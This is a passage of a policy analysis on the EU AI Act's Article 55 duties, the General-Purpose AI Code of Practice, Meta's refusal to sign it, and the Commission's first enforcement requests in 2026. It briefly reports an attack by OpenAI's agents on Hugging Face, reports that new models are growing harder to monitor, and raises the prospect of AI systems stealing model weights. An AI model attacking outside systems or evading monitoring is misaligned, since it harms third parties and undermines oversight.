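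- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may pose in the EU
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- give the model and the hardware it runs on adequate protection against cyberattacks

Article 55 is more than a duty to explain, because it also requires providers to mitigate risks and secure their models. But it does not specify how much mitigation is enough or what level of security is "adequate".

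In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interpreted the reporting duty broadly. Under these guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and the theft of the model's weights, must be reported even if no one is hurt. California's office decided that it did not have to be sent a report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but OpenAI notified the EU of the same attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

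The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the missing detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and a chapter on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter described it as "a way of complying", not the only one.

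Under Article 55, until the EU adopts formal technical standards, a provider that does not follow an approved code "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". A company can therefore refuse the code without breaking the law, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are good enough.

### What refusal costs

The Commission's guidelines describe how it means to treat the two groups.

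| | Provider that follows the code | Provider that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The measures it has taken under the code | Its own measures and why they satisfy the Act, for instance in a "gap analysis" against the code |
| What the AI Office checks | Mainly whether the provider keeps to the code | Whether the alternative is adequate |
| Requests for information and for access to test the model | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
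| Fines | The Commission may reduce them in recognition of the commitments | No such reduction |

The maximum fine is the same for companies that sign the code and those that don't: 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $164 billion in 2024, that would be almost $5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

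A company that refuses to sign therefore mainly faces more questions and a weaker position if something goes wrong. The Commission says it needs more detail to judge a non-signatory because it knows less about how the company works. Even so, the prospect of less scrutiny and smaller fines for signatories led the US administration to accuse the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

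### Comply or explain

European company law has long had a similar rule. Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a governance code or state publicly where they depart from it and why. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A 2006 directive brought this "comply or explain" approach to listed companies across the EU.

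*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined whether 245 non-financial British companies followed the code between 1998 and 2004, and what reasons they gave when they did not. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code frequently gave standard, uninformative explanations. The rise may reflect real changes in how boards worked, or companies may have found it easier to conform than to justify an exception.

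The corporate rule relies on shareholders to judge the reasons. They can sell their shares or vote against directors, but most have little incentive to study a paragraph about board structure, and no regulator decides whether the reason is good enough. Under the AI Act, the Commission makes that decision and can demand more information or test the model itself, which should make it harder for a company to keep relying on a stock answer.

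The AI Act requires less public disclosure than the rules for listed companies, whose explanations appear in annual reports that journalists and investors can read. Confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets cover what an AI company submits under Article 55, so outsiders cannot compare Meta's reasons with OpenAI's unless the companies publish them.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's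 AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

xAI took a middle course at the end of July and signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the whole code but warned about unintended consequences of the Act.

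The Commission announced the first group of signatories, about 26 companies, on 1 August. The number on the official list has since varied as small firms have joined and left. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is absent, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

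Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight signed the whole European code, xAI signed part of it, and 11 signed none of it. Most of those 11 had already published a framework or were no longer at the frontier, so we can infer little from their absence. Mistral signed the code even though it never published the framework it had promised in Seoul and was among the European companies that asked the EU to delay the Act for two years, which the Commission declined to do. A European company that sells mainly to Europeans has more to lose from a bad relationship with the Commission than from ignoring a summit declaration.

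### Is Meta's argument a good one?

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has more merit than the Commission's supporters usually acknowledge. A company that signs the code takes on many detailed commitments, and the Commission monitors whether it keeps them, but the company could keep them all and still be found in breach of the Act. Only formal European standards will give companies a legal presumption of conformity, and none yet exist for these duties.

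Refusing to sign does not free a company from the code entirely either. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code point by point, which makes it the yardstick for everyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, similarly interprets the Commission's first formal requests as showing that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the chapters do go further than the Act, that expectation would extend the law for companies that never agreed to the extra measures. The Commission can also give an approved code general validity throughout the EU.

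But Meta arguably chose the more uncertain option, because Article 55 is far vaguer than the code, and a company that has not signed has to guess what the Commission will accept as adequate. Fines are for breaches of the Act, so a company that thinks a measure in the code exceeds the law can skip it and explain why. xAI objected to some chapters and signed another. Meta refused all three, and Kaplan's statement did not identify the measures he considered excessive, so neither the Commission nor anyone else can assess his claim.

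That reply is convincing on legal uncertainty but does not settle whether the code goes too far. Meta may also have refused to sign because a breach of a vague duty is harder to prove, though it did not give this reason.

### The year without enforcement

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office could engage with them only informally. Non-signatories were bound by the same law as signatories, but the Commission could not yet penalise them for failing to explain themselves.

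For models already on the market in August 2025, including the Llama models Meta had released by then, companies do not have to comply until August 2027.

In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The package did not change the date for general-purpose models, which are a separate category, and the Commission's powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

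Shortly before that date, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Meta does not seem to have published an equivalent account of its own measures.

### The first formal questions

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

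More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Unlike a reminder under the Biological Weapons Convention, these letters have legal consequences. A company must answer a formal request, and if it does not, the Commission can send a second one. Silence is the easiest way to refuse in the other regimes, but here ignoring the second request can lead to a fine even if the company has done nothing else wrong. Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission chose its targets largely by how much companies had already told it.

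It is not publicly known whether Meta received one of these requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. There is also no public sign that Meta has given the Commission an alternative justification, or that the Commission has accepted or rejected one. The same is true of xAI, which owes an alternative account of its transparency and copyright measures.

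Meta may still have explained itself to the Commission, since any submission would be confidential. The safety framework that Meta published in February 2025 might form part of a submission, but it was written five months before the code was finished, so it could not include the comparison that the Commission suggests. Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, reported on 30 November that Meta had told the Commission about the coming EU release of its Muse agent, so the two are at least in contact.

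The Commission's best-documented follow-up was with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code. In November it asked them how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The questions followed the companies' incidents rather than any refusal. Meta's models had also been involved in the incidents that preceded the August requests, but Uuk mentions no similar follow-up with Meta.

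Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This criticism applies to companies that signed the code as much as to Meta. The Commission, unlike California, has the legal power to evaluate models itself, but it needs the staff and technical skill to do so.

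### Muse and the open-source exemption

Meta will find it harder to keep its position vague with its next models. It built its reputation in AI on releasing model weights, and the Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, or models whose licences restrict use once a product reaches a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences did.

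In October 2026 Meta announced that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude, but did not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If Meta's claim is right, the company would struggle to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and publishing the weights would not remove its duties under Article 55. Meta would owe the Commission a full account of how it had tested and secured the model before offering it in Europe. Unless Meta publishes that account, outsiders may learn how good the account was only if the Commission takes action against the company.
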